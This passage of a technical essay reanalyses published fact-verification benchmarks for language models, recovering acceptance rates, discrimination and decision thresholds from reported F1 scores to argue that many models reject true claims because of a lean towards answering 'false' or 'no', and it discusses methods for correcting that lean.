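The published scores have only two decimals, so a score of 0.52 could be anything from 0.515 to 0.525. When GPT-4o mini answered from memory, its recall was therefore between 35% and 37% and its precision between 92% and 99%. (Using the rounded base rate of 54% instead of the exact counts is enough to move precision to 97%.) With search results, it made between 251 and 279 mistakes in total, but its recall could be anywhere from 84% to 94% and its precision from 89% to 97%. The evidence more than doubled its recall, but it's unclear whether the model then rejected true claims more often than it accepted false ones.

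The method can be checked against Segala's thesis, which reports measured precision and recall for the four open models with the direct prompt. The values recovered from FactCheck's rounded F1 scores are all within 1.5 percentage points of the measured ones.

The next table gives the share of true facts accepted on FactBench, then the share of false facts accepted. The direct-prompt figures for the open models are calculated from Segala's measurements. The rest are calculated from F1 scores, and those with search results may be off by about five points.

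| Model | Direct | Few-shot | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 70% / 20% | 79% / 24% | 93% / 14% |
| Llama3.1 | 68% / 19% | 74% / 27% | 84% / 21% |
| Mistral | 57% / 13% | 89% / 35% | 94% / 26% |
| Qwen2.5 | 40% / 6% | 70% / 23% | 96% / 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% / 2% | 33% / 3% | 89% / 8% |

Converting these shares into discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) separates two things that F1 mixes together.

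| Model | d′: direct, few-shot, search | c: direct, few-shot, search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.6 | +0.1, 0.0, −0.2 |
| Llama3.1 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.8 | +0.2, 0.0, −0.1 |
| Mistral | 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 | +0.5, −0.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.3, 1.3, 2.5 | +0.9, +0.1, −0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7, 1.5, 2.6 | +1.2, +1.2, +0.1 |

With the direct prompt, the four open models were about equally good at telling true facts from false ones. Their recall still ranged from 40% to 70%, because some had a much higher threshold than others for answering "true".

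Shami and colleagues conclude that open models such as Gemma2 outperform GPT-4o mini from memory. Gemma2 did have the higher F1 and accuracy, judging about 75% of the FactBench facts correctly, compared with about 65% for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini was at least as good at telling true facts from false ones, and scored lower because it answered "true" too rarely. Its d′, which measures this ability, lies between 1.4 and 2.3 after allowing for rounding. With a neutral threshold, a d′ of 1.7 would have made it right about 80% of the time. This relies on the equal-width assumption, and GPT-4o mini accepted so few false facts that its d′ is less certain than the other models'.

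A low prior would explain this. Someone who doesn't know where a minor politician was born should give any particular town a small chance of being right, since there are thousands of towns. A model that hasn't learned the birthplace and reasons the same way will reject the true town along with the false ones. That would be sensible if the towns were picked at random, but half the facts in the test are true, and the model has no information about how the test was put together. A web page that names the birthplace could outweigh the low prior, though the benchmark records only verdicts and can't confirm that this happened.

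Search results also led some models to accept more false facts. Qwen2.5 accepted 6% of false facts from memory and about 23% with search results, and Mistral went from 13% to about 26%. Pages about a person tend to mention many of the places and people connected with them, and a model can mistake these mentions for evidence of a false fact. With search results, Gemma2 got better at both accepting true facts and rejecting false ones.

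### Could missing answers explain the rejections?

Blocked replies could have inflated GPT-4o mini's count of false rejections, as abstentions may have done for GPT-4 in KGValidator. Shami and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure service and report that its content filter blocked some facts on sensitive topics. They don't say how many facts it blocked or how they scored those facts.

If the filter reacts to the fact itself, blocked replies could account for at most about a quarter of the 964 rejections from memory. When GPT-4o mini checked the same facts with search results, it failed to accept at most 233 of the true ones, taking the least favourable rounding. The filter would have blocked the same facts in both settings, and adding web pages to the prompt should, if anything, make a block more likely.

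Segala found that the four open models gave a valid verdict in every reply to the direct prompt, so missing answers do not explain any of the true facts they failed to accept. Qwen2.5, for example, judged 60% of FactBench's true facts to be false. The guided and few-shot results are less certain, because the system marked a reply as invalid if the model repeatedly broke the format.

### Eleven false facts in YAGO

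On YAGO, every model had an F1 between 0.01 and 0.03 for false facts, whatever the prompt and with or without search results. F1 for true facts reached 0.96. Shami and colleagues interpret this gap as a strong bias towards answering "true".

GPT-4o mini's F1 scores with the direct prompt, 0.48 for true facts and 0.02 for false ones, contradict the idea of a bias towards "true". F1 for true facts equals 2TP / (TP + FP + 1,375), and FP is at most 11 because there are only 11 false facts. TP must therefore be between 434 and 438, so recall was about 32% and GPT-4o mini answered "false" to roughly 940 true facts.

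It also did well on the false facts, of which it must have rejected at least 8 of 11. With fewer, its F1 for false facts would have been below 0.015, too low to round to the published 0.02. Even rejecting all 11 would have given an F1 of only 0.023, because it also wrongly rejected about 940 true facts.

Segala's measurements allow the same count for the open models.

| Model, direct prompt | True facts accepted (of 1,375) | False facts rejected (of 11) | F1, "false" |
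|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 963 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Llama3.1 | 755 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Mistral | 580 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 369 | 10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 436 | 8 to 11 | 0.02 |

Qwen2.5 caught ten of the false facts and Gemma2 caught four, and both have an F1 of 0.02.

The bias that Shami and colleagues describe fits Gemma2 better. With the direct prompt, it accepted most facts of both kinds: 70% of the true ones and 7 of the 11 false ones. With few-shot examples, its scores imply that it accepted about 86% of the true facts and 9 of the 11 false ones. Even so, with the direct prompt it called 416 facts false, far too many for a collection in which all but 11 were true.

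Even a good verifier can have a low F1 for false facts on YAGO, so a low score is little evidence that a verifier is bad. The verifier from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, would score about 0.11. A verifier that caught all 11 false facts would need to accept more than 98% of the true ones to reach 0.5.

The labels aren't reliable enough for such a test either. The YAGO sample comes from *KGEval* (2016), which paid crowd workers one cent per fact to judge whether it was true. The workers' labels matched those of experts on 93 of 100 facts. If that rate held for the YAGO sample, about 97 of its labels would be wrong, and only 11 facts are labelled false. Some of those 11 may well be true, and some of the 1,375 labelled true may be false.

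The scores for true facts are more informative because the benchmark contains many of them. GPT-4o mini's recall on true facts rose from about 32% with the direct prompt to about 80% with search results, the same recovery as on FactBench.

### What the few-shot examples changed

Shami and colleagues found that few-shot prompting consistently improved performance, but on FactBench it mostly moved the threshold for accepting a fact. Qwen2.5's recall rose from 40% to 70%, but the model also accepted 23% of the false facts, up from 6%, and its d′ stayed at 1.3. Examples of both true and false facts may lead a model to treat both as common, much as stating a base rate in the prompt does.

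F1 can stay the same despite such a shift, as it did for Mistral. Its F1 for false facts was 0.73 both with the direct prompt and with examples, which Shami and colleagues describe as stable performance on false claims. Yet the share of false facts it accepted rose from 13% to about 35%. Mistral also rejected fewer true facts, and the two changes cancelled out in the F1 formula.

The examples barely changed GPT-4o mini's results on FactBench. On DBpedia, they made the model even stricter, and its F1 for true facts fell from 0.56 to 0.36. Llama3.1's score also fell there, from 0.81 to 0.69. The improvement was therefore less consistent than the paper concludes.

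These scores are particularly misleading on DBpedia because 85% of the facts in that dataset are true. Mistral with few-shot examples has the highest F1 for true facts there, 0.89, and GPT-4o mini with few-shot examples has the lowest, 0.36. The recovered rates lead to a different conclusion about the models.

| Few-shot, DBpedia | True facts accepted | False facts accepted | d′ | F1, "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
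| Mistral | 92% | 84% | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 4% | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Mistral accepted nearly everything, which gives a high score when 85% of the facts are true. A program that always answered "true" would score 0.92. GPT-4o mini rejected nearly everything, but the facts it accepted were much more likely to be true. Allowing for rounding, its d′ was between 0.8 and 1.3, clearly better than Mistral's.

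Averaged over the three datasets, GPT-4o mini's few-shot score for true facts is 0.40, while random guessing would get about 0.62. The model could still tell true facts from false ones better than random guessing, which has a d′ of zero. It scored lower because it answered "true" less often than random guessing, which does so half the time. Shami and colleagues instead take results like this as a sign that a poor method can make a model reason worse than a coin flip.

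Large models also reject true facts. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) gave few-shot prompts to DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 685 billion parameters. From memory, it rejected 48% of the true facts in DBpedia and 31% of those in a version of FactBench with more false facts. It accepted 18% and 6% of the false facts, respectively.

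Marchesin and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama3.1 on the same DBpedia sample, with few-shot examples. It accepted 75% of the true facts and 57% of the false ones. In FactCheck, Llama3.1 of the same size, also with few-shot examples, accepted about 56% and 33%. The d′ is similar in the two studies, at 0.5 and 0.6, but c is −0.4 in Marchesin and colleagues' study and about +0.2 in FactCheck. Whether a model looks lenient or strict can therefore change with the set-up, as it did for GPT-3.5 on KGValidator's datasets.

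This may be why an earlier study of DBpedia found the opposite imbalance. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024), which created the sample, reports that language models tended to overestimate how much of it is true. With FactCheck's direct prompt, all five models underestimated that share. Gemma2 came closest, accepting 76% of the facts, and GPT-4o mini accepted 37%.

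### Why search results helped less on DBpedia

On DBpedia, documents had mixed effects. The table gives the shares of true and false facts accepted, as before.

| Model | Direct | Search results | d′: direct, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 80% / 53% | 69% / 36% | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Llama3.1 | 75% / 58% | 63% / 38% | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Mistral | 70% / 44% | 75% / 43% | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 48% / 22% | 74% / 40% | 0.7, 0.9 |
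| GPT-4o mini | 40% / 19% | 63% / 30% | 0.6, 0.9 |

Documents made Gemma2 and Llama3.1 stricter and Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini more lenient, so the five models became much closer in strictness. Their ability to tell true facts from false ones improved only slightly. Gemma2 accepted far fewer false facts with documents, even though its F1 for true facts fell from 0.85 to 0.79. True facts are so common in DBpedia that the extra false rejections lowered this score more than the extra errors caught raised it.

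Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's variety makes retrieval harder. DBpedia has 1,092 relations, many of them obscure or oddly named, so the system may turn a triple into a vague sentence and then search for the wrong thing. The facts themselves are also harder, since the models' d′ was already much lower than on FactBench before any search. A real extraction error often links two related things by the wrong relation, and a page that mentions both can easily seem to support it. Removing Wikipedia probably hurt too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the system also removed it for FactBench, where retrieval worked well. Age may matter for some facts, because FactCheck counts a fact as true if the knowledge graph's snapshot supports it, and DBpedia's snapshot is from October 2015.

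An analysis of the models' mistakes helps only a little to choose between these causes. Shami and colleagues asked each open model to explain its own errors, grouped similar explanations by computer and named the groups. The group totals closely match the number of mistakes in the retrieval runs. On DBpedia, about 59% of the errors concerned places or nationalities. Only 12% were grouped as cases where the documents lacked the relevant information, compared with 8% on FactBench. If the explanations are right, the models usually had relevant text and misjudged it.

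That assumption is doubtful, because a model's explanation of its mistake may not be the real cause. The groups also don't separate false acceptances from false rejections. Places are also common in the data. According to *Benchmarking Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020), FactBench's ten relations include birthplace, place of death and place of foundation. Places made up 59% of the errors in FactBench too. In YAGO, the largest group of errors, at 53%, involved relationships between people, such as marriage. A separate breakdown of DBpedia found fewer errors for widely known facts, which is consistent with both memory and the web covering famous subjects better.

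More searching can help when the first search fails. In *AgentKGV*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on facts with rare relations from T-REx, a collection that matches triples to text. They made the false facts hard to spot by replacing the correct object with a similar one. Half of the facts were true, so the same algebra works on their F1 scores.

| Qwen2.5 7B on T-REx | True facts accepted | False facts accepted |
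|---|---|---|
| Memory | 50% | 16% |
| One search | 65% | 9% |
| About five searches, with reasoning in between | 75% | 8% |

Here the evidence reduced both kinds of mistake. But on a Korean company's knowledge graph, whose false facts were real extraction errors, a single search lowered Qwen2.5's recall from 48% to 26% and its acceptance of false facts from 41% to 22%. Gemma2 changed in the same direction on DBpedia, and a model that treats a failed search as a reason for doubt would behave this way. The scoring may exaggerate the effect, though, because Heo and colleagues counted a reply with no valid verdict as "false" when a model used retrieval. Their full system, which they trained for the task and which rewrites its own searches, raised recall on the Korean facts to about 78%. It also accepted 56% of the false facts, so at least part of that gain came from a lower threshold for accepting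 a fact as true.

### Majority voting

If models make different mistakes, a vote among them should cancel some of them out. Shami and colleagues had the four open models vote on each fact. Three or four votes for "true" counted as "true", and a larger model or GPT-4o mini broke ties.

Whether voting helped depended on the prompt. On FactBench with the direct prompt, the vote was right about 72% of the time, compared with 75% for Gemma2 alone. With few-shot examples, it was right about 80% of the time, two or three points better than the best single model in the vote. With search results, it was right about 90% of the time, the same as Gemma2 alone.

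With the direct prompt, Gemma2 accepted true facts most often of the four models, and the other three could outvote it. When they all lack a fact, a vote repeats the false rejection. Voting did protect against picking the worst model, with an F1 for true facts of about 0.69, well above Qwen2.5's 0.55.

The models also tended to be right and wrong about the same facts. With the direct prompt, all four were right about the same 4,600 or so facts, while their individual accuracies would imply only about 2,400 if their mistakes were independent. They agreed even more with search results because they were all reading the same pages, and the share of tied votes fell from 16–19% to 6–9%. This left fewer mistakes that a vote could correct, and the choice of tie-breaker hardly mattered.

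In *FactCheck*, the master's thesis that developed the retrieval system, Shami (2025) reports that voting with search results scored 90% on FactBench, 87% on YAGO and 70% on DBpedia. A program that always answered "true" would catch no errors, yet it would be right about 85% of the DBpedia facts and 99% of the YAGO facts.

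## Matched true and false statements: a preference for answering "false" or "no"

When GPT-4o mini answered from memory, it rejected most of FactBench's true facts. It may have judged them unlikely, or it may have tended to answer "F" whenever it was unsure. Unlike scores on unrelated true and false claims, scores on pairs of opposite statements can separate these explanations, because exactly one statement in each pair is true and both require the same knowledge.

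Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, built such pairs from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. One question is whether a computer can be programmed entirely in Boolean algebra. The true statement was that the answer is "Yes", and the false statement was that it is "No". The models saw each statement separately, with a passage of relevant facts, and had to judge it true or false according to the passage.

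| Model | True statements judged false | False statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, June 2023) | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26% | 18% |

These models are very old. The percentages exclude replies that gave neither verdict, which were 17–19% of Mistral's replies and about 1% or less of the other models'.

Wrong beliefs about the questions can't explain the gap. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the answer to a question is "no". It will reject the true statement that the answer is "yes" and accept the false statement that it is "no", so it makes one mistake of each kind. A model that always accepts whichever statement it finds more likely would make as many mistakes on true statements as on false ones, however bad its beliefs were.

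ChatGPT did not behave this way. When Song and colleagues asked it the 2,290 questions directly, it got 691 wrong. If its verdicts on the statements had followed those answers, it would have made about 691 mistakes on each set. Instead, it made 1,068 on the true statements and 509 on the false ones. For at least 556 questions, about a quarter of the total, it must have called both the true statement and its opposite false.

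### Two opposite statements, both "false"

One of these questions asks whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. The right answer is yes. The passage describes what quartz is made of and how common it is.

When told that the answer is "No", ChatGPT correctly replied "False" and explained that quartz could still be useful in various ways. When told that the answer is "Yes", it contradicted that explanation by replying "False" again, on the grounds that quartz doesn't produce oxygen or directly sustain life.

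The instructions were to judge by the passage, which doesn't mention any uses of quartz, so a strict reader might reject both statements. ChatGPT's explanations don't fit this reasoning, but its reply to another question does. That question was whether one would hire someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with arithmetic, to do surveying work. ChatGPT wrote that the passage alone could not settle whether the true statement was true or false, but still answered "False". The instructions asked only for "True" or "False", so ChatGPT probably rejected some true statements because it couldn't settle them from the passage.

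### Confidence, wrong memories and rewritten questions

The models were also generally more confident when they wrongly answered "false" than when they wrongly answered "true". GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than Mistral but was much more confident in them, so ignoring its low-confidence verdicts would have removed few of the cases where it wrongly rejected a true claim.

The imbalance was larger for questions that a model had answered incorrectly without the passage. A wrong memory alone should add mistakes equally on true and false statements, so the larger imbalance needs another explanation. Perhaps neither answer is strongly favored when the passage contradicts the model's memory, and the model defaults to "false" in those cases.

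Song and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having each model rewrite its own input. The model split the question into simpler ones, extracted the relevant facts from the passage and put them in order. It then rephrased the original question several times and answered each version before giving its final verdict. The table below shows the results before and after rewriting, with discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) calculated from the published counts.

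| Model | True judged false | False judged true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% → 59% | 27% → 24% | 0.5 → 0.5 | +0.4 → +0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 47% → 38% | 22% → 21% | 0.8 → 1.1 | +0.3 → +0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 26% → 45% | 18% → 10% | 1.6 → 1.4 | +0.1 → +0.6 |

Song and colleagues report that rewriting helped Mistral and ChatGPT. Mistral improved only in its raw count of false rejections, which fell from 1,052 to 876. The number of replies in which it gave neither verdict rose from 429 to 792, and when it did give a verdict, its error rate on true statements rose slightly.

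Rewriting made GPT-4 much stricter. While extracting facts, it often replied that the passage contained no information related to the question. It then seems to have answered "false" because the information was missing.

### The meaning of "no" or the word itself

In a follow-up, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) asked each question in two formats. In the first, the model answered "yes" or "no". In the second, it chose between two full statements with the same meanings. A model that rates a claim as probably false should reject it in both formats, while a preference for the word "no" should appear only in the first.

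They also sorted the questions by how each model had answered them in an earlier test without a passage. A question counted as known if the model had answered it correctly, and as unknown if the model had replied that it couldn't answer. A third group held the questions that the model had answered wrongly. The table gives accuracy on questions whose answer is "no" minus accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes", in percentage points, averaged over seven datasets. A positive number means that the model leaned towards "no".

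| Model | Known: statements | Known: yes/no | Unknown: statements | Unknown: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | −19 | +10 | −15 | +64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +12 | +34 | +26 | +83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | −15 | +13 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | 0 | −16 | +27 |

Every model except Mistral leaned more towards "no" in the yes/no format than when choosing between statements, and the difference was largest when the model didn't know the answer. GPT-4o even leaned the other way when choosing between statements, a reversal that a low prior can't explain. The same lean towards "no" could account for some of GPT-4o mini's rejections in FactCheck, where it also had to give a one-letter verdict on facts it may not have known.

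On unknown questions, adding a relevant passage reduced GPT-4o's lean toward "no" in the yes/no format from 27 points to 15, and offering the option "Unanswerable" eliminated it. With that option, 62% of its wrong "no" answers became "Unanswerable", compared with 34% of its correct "yes" answers. Many of the "no" answers therefore meant "I don't know".

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the lean to 42 points. One question was whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. GPT-4o first answered "yes", which was correct. When told to reason, it named the author, Matt Cohen, said there was no widely available information that he had attended the university, and changed its answer.

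Part of the effect comes from producing the word "no". When the researchers labelled the answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", so the model could reply with a letter, the preference for "no" shrank in most cases for every model except Mistral. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, found a possible mechanism. Some attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on, focus on the negative answer word in the instructions regardless of the question. Retraining those heads narrowed the gap between precision and recall.

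### Do models say "no" even when it means agreement?

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models do the same, using about 38,000 question variations on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. The other wordings asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid. In the last case, "no" means that the clause is valid.

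The table shows the English results, out of 3,394 questions for each wording.

| Model | Neutral: second option | "Is it ...?": "no" | "Do you agree ...?": "no" | "Do you disagree ...?": "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 1,390 |
| Mistral 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 734 |
| Gemma2 27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,605 |
| Llama3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,476 |

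Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no" in English, regardless of what "no" means in the question. Braun bases this on the "disagree" wording, in which four of the five models said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral wording.

But answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to choosing the first option in the neutral wording, so this comparison uses the wrong baseline. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times and answered "no" 1,476 times. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first option.

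Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" wordings gives the same result. A consistent model answers "no" to exactly one wording of each statement, so its two counts of "no" should add up to 3,394. GPT-4o's total is close to that, at 3,453. The other four models' totals are between 2,374 and 2,712, so they answered "no" too rarely.

All five models rejected the first option more often when the question asserted it than when the wording was neutral, whether rejecting it required "no" or "yes". Braun's English data therefore fit a reluctance to endorse an asserted claim better than a preference for a particular word. The neutral wording always listed the same option first, however, which may also have favoured that option. Either way, asking a fact-checker "Is this true?" produces more rejections than offering it two options, but reversing the question wouldn't fix this.

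These extra rejections can help or hurt. With the plain yes/no wording, GPT-4o's correct rejections in English rose by 48% and its false rejections by 29%. Llama3.3 70B wrongly accepted very few items in one task on non-compete clauses, so becoming stricter mostly lowered its accuracy. Mistral had wrongly accepted 40 items in a task about confidentiality, and becoming stricter helped.

German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, for example, the yes/no wording raised Llama3.1's rejections from 311 to 721 but lowered GPT-4o's from 623 to 472. Each of these languages had only one task, so the results can't separate the effect of the language from that of the task.

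### The direction depends on the model

Newer models don't share a single preference either. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from simple premises, such as whether a person who must be at a party is probably there. They measured each model's preference as its accuracy when "yes" was right minus its accuracy when "no" was right. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The direction varied even within a family. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 leaned towards "no" by 57 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version leaned towards "yes" by 28 points.

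Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no" by 25 points, but mostly because of reversed questions, such as whether a conclusion was false. Fact-checkers usually ask the affirmative question, and the next table shows how often three commercial models answered "yes" to it.

| Model | Valid conclusions accepted | Invalid conclusions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 35% |
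| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 11% |

On these questions Opus 4.7 was almost neutral, Sonnet 4.6 was lenient and GPT-5.4-mini was strict. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models may behave differently in normal use.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answers, so the study measures leanings rather than mistakes. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action and swapped the order of the answers, to separate a pull towards a word from a pull towards the place where an answer appears. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards "no" and 0.21 towards the answer printed last. Reasoning removed most of this. The pull was strongest on dilemmas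 where a model was close to undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view. Similarly, GPT-4o's lean towards "no" was strongest on questions it couldn't answer.

Pressure from a user can also shift models' yes/no answers towards "no". Huang and Zhang (2026) found this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where a scripted user challenged the answers of eleven leading models.

Studies of "truth bias" measure how often a model judges a text truthful, whether or not it is. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave models 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive. Three reasoning models judged 59% of the reviews truthful on average, compared with 71% for three models without built-in reasoning. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, judged 79% truthful, compared with 55% for its counterpart without reasoning, V3. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably reduce truth bias. These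 figures may not carry over to factual claims, because a review offers few facts to check.

Newer reasoning models can still accept false premises. According to *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting did so on 36% of mathematics problems that the researchers had made contradictory.

### Estimating and subtracting the preference

The usual correction assumes that an answer preference adds the same amount to the log-odds of "true" for every claim. If so, one can estimate that amount and subtract it. Hasan and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

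The oldest, which they trace to work by Zhao and colleagues in 2021, uses an input with no content. Replace the claim with a placeholder such as "N/A" and see how the verifier answers. Suppose it gives "true" a probability of 20% and "false" 80%. It then gives a real claim a 40% probability of being true. Divide each probability by the one for the placeholder:

"true": 0.40 / 0.20 = 2

"false": 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

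When the corrected scores are rescaled to add up to one, the probability of "true" is 2 / 2.75, or 73%, which changes the verdict from "false" to "true". A claim that started at 10% would rise only to 31% and stay rejected. The correction has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the threshold from 50% to 20%.

This method's weakness is that nobody knows what an unbiased verifier should answer about "N/A", and "false" seems a reasonable reply. A later version replaces the placeholder with words from the subject area.

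A third method estimates the verifier's bias from its average answer over a batch of real claims. If the average probability of "true" is 30%, the correction raises the claim at 40% to 61%. This works if about half the claims are true. But in a batch of rumours of which 10% are true, a calibrated verifier with no answer preference would average 10%. The method would treat this justified doubt as a bias and raise a rumour with a 30% chance of being true to 79%.

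Counterbalanced wording avoids this problem by asking about each claim twice. Suppose a verifier says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether a claim is true and 40% of the time when asked whether it is false. Without a preference for either word, the two shares would add up to 100%. They fall 30 points short, which is the pull towards "no". To estimate the belief, average the "yes" share for the first question with the "no" share for the second:

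(30% + 60%) / 2 = 45%

The verifier is slightly doubtful, but much less so than its 30% suggested.

Dong and colleagues asked models whether taking an action was wise, and also whether it was unwise or a mistake. Some models were consistently cautious, answering "yes" to 19–36% of the "wise" questions and 75–90% of the "unwise" or "mistake" questions. Others showed a preference for the word "no", mostly giving that answer to both kinds of question.

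The reversed question has to be worded unambiguously. In Hasan and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 18% of the time with "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that ...?" can sound like a request for agreement, and Sonnet answered "yes" to 85% of the questions phrased this way.

### What the correction cannot repair

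Subtracting a constant doesn't change which claims the verifier rates as more likely, so it can't improve discrimination. ChatGPT misjudged 47% of Song and colleagues' true statements and 22% of the false ones, about 35% on average. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, it would misjudge about 34% of each. The correction would make the two kinds of mistake equally common but hardly reduce their total. The same is true of Mistral and GPT-4.

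Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar trade-off in Barkett and colleagues' results. When the prompt stated that half the reviews were deceptive, the model judged 56% of them truthful, down from 80%. It correctly identified more of the deceptive reviews (50%, up from 33%) but fewer of the truthful ones (61%, down from 92%), and its overall accuracy fell from 63% to 56%.

Unlike a constant, a better score can improve discrimination. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on true and false statements in eight languages. In English, the raw probability of the word "True" ranked a true statement above a false one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised this to 74%, because the raw score also depends on how much probability goes to other words. Another score, which needs no answer word, compares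 the probability the model gives the statement's text after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. It reached 78% and was also better calibrated in English than the other two.

A single constant correction also can't suit every claim if the preference for "no" depends on the model's knowledge. GPT-4o showed almost no such preference on questions within its knowledge and a strong one on questions outside it. A correction based on the average would push it towards "yes" on the first group, where it needs almost no correction, and would only partly remove the preference on the second.

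Counterbalancing can miss a pull towards affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposes. In Huang's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference for "yes" or "no". But when Huang replaced those words with neutral letters and varied the wording and order separately, the model had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Huang and Zhang point out that averaging over two wordings cancels a bias only if both answers can move. If a model already always says "no" to one wording, a further push towards "no" affects only the other, and part of that push will remain in the average and look like a change of belief.

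A model's internal states can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, simple classifiers trained on the internal states of six open models identified almost perfectly which statements were true, including negated ones. Several of the models still answered poorly before the training that turns them into assistants, and that training corrected their answers.

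## When the evidence contradicts what the model already believes

Search results led GPT-4o mini to accept most of the true FactBench facts that it had rejected from memory. Following the documents corrects mistakes when they are right, but it can also replace a correct verdict with a wrong one if the documents are wrong. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change with a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), using seven models from 2023 to 2025.

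Research on such conflicts predates PAVE. Longpre and colleagues set out a framework for studying them in 2021, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) tested verifiers on claims about Wikipedia topics. ChatGPT was right about 82% of the claims from memory and 94% with the correct passage, but only 24% with a fabricated sentence that pointed to the wrong verdict. With both the passage and the fabrication, it was right about 59%. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises ClashEval, a 2024 study in which models replaced their own correct answer with wrong retrieved content in more than 60% of cases, though less often when the error was implausible.

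### Confident or uncertain, right or wrong

Sun and colleagues first had each model judge each claim ten times without evidence, answering "support" or "refute". They dropped claims on which the model declined to answer. They counted the model as confident if all ten verdicts agreed and uncertain otherwise. Comparing the verdicts with the correct label then gave four states.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
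| All ten verdicts agree | confident and right | confident and wrong |
| The verdicts differ | uncertain and right | uncertain and wrong |

A model can return the same verdict ten times without being very confident in it if its temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, is low. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "support" a probability of 70% returns "support" 70% of the time. Sun and colleagues used 0.3, which raises the odds to the power 1/0.3. Odds of 7 to 3 become about 17 to 1, so the model returns "support" 94% of the time, and all ten verdicts agree in more than half of such cases. In a separate check of GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 1, though, claims with five identical verdicts mostly had probabilities close to 100%.

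Consistent verdicts were also often wrong. When GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict ten times, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 41% when its verdicts differed. DeepSeek-v3's figures were 65% and 48%. GPT-4o mini was confident in 93% of its mistakes. Consistent verdicts were more likely to be right than inconsistent ones, but a verifier that reported near-certainty whenever its verdicts agreed would be badly calibrated.

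Asking a model to state its confidence has similar problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

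### How PAVE contradicts the model

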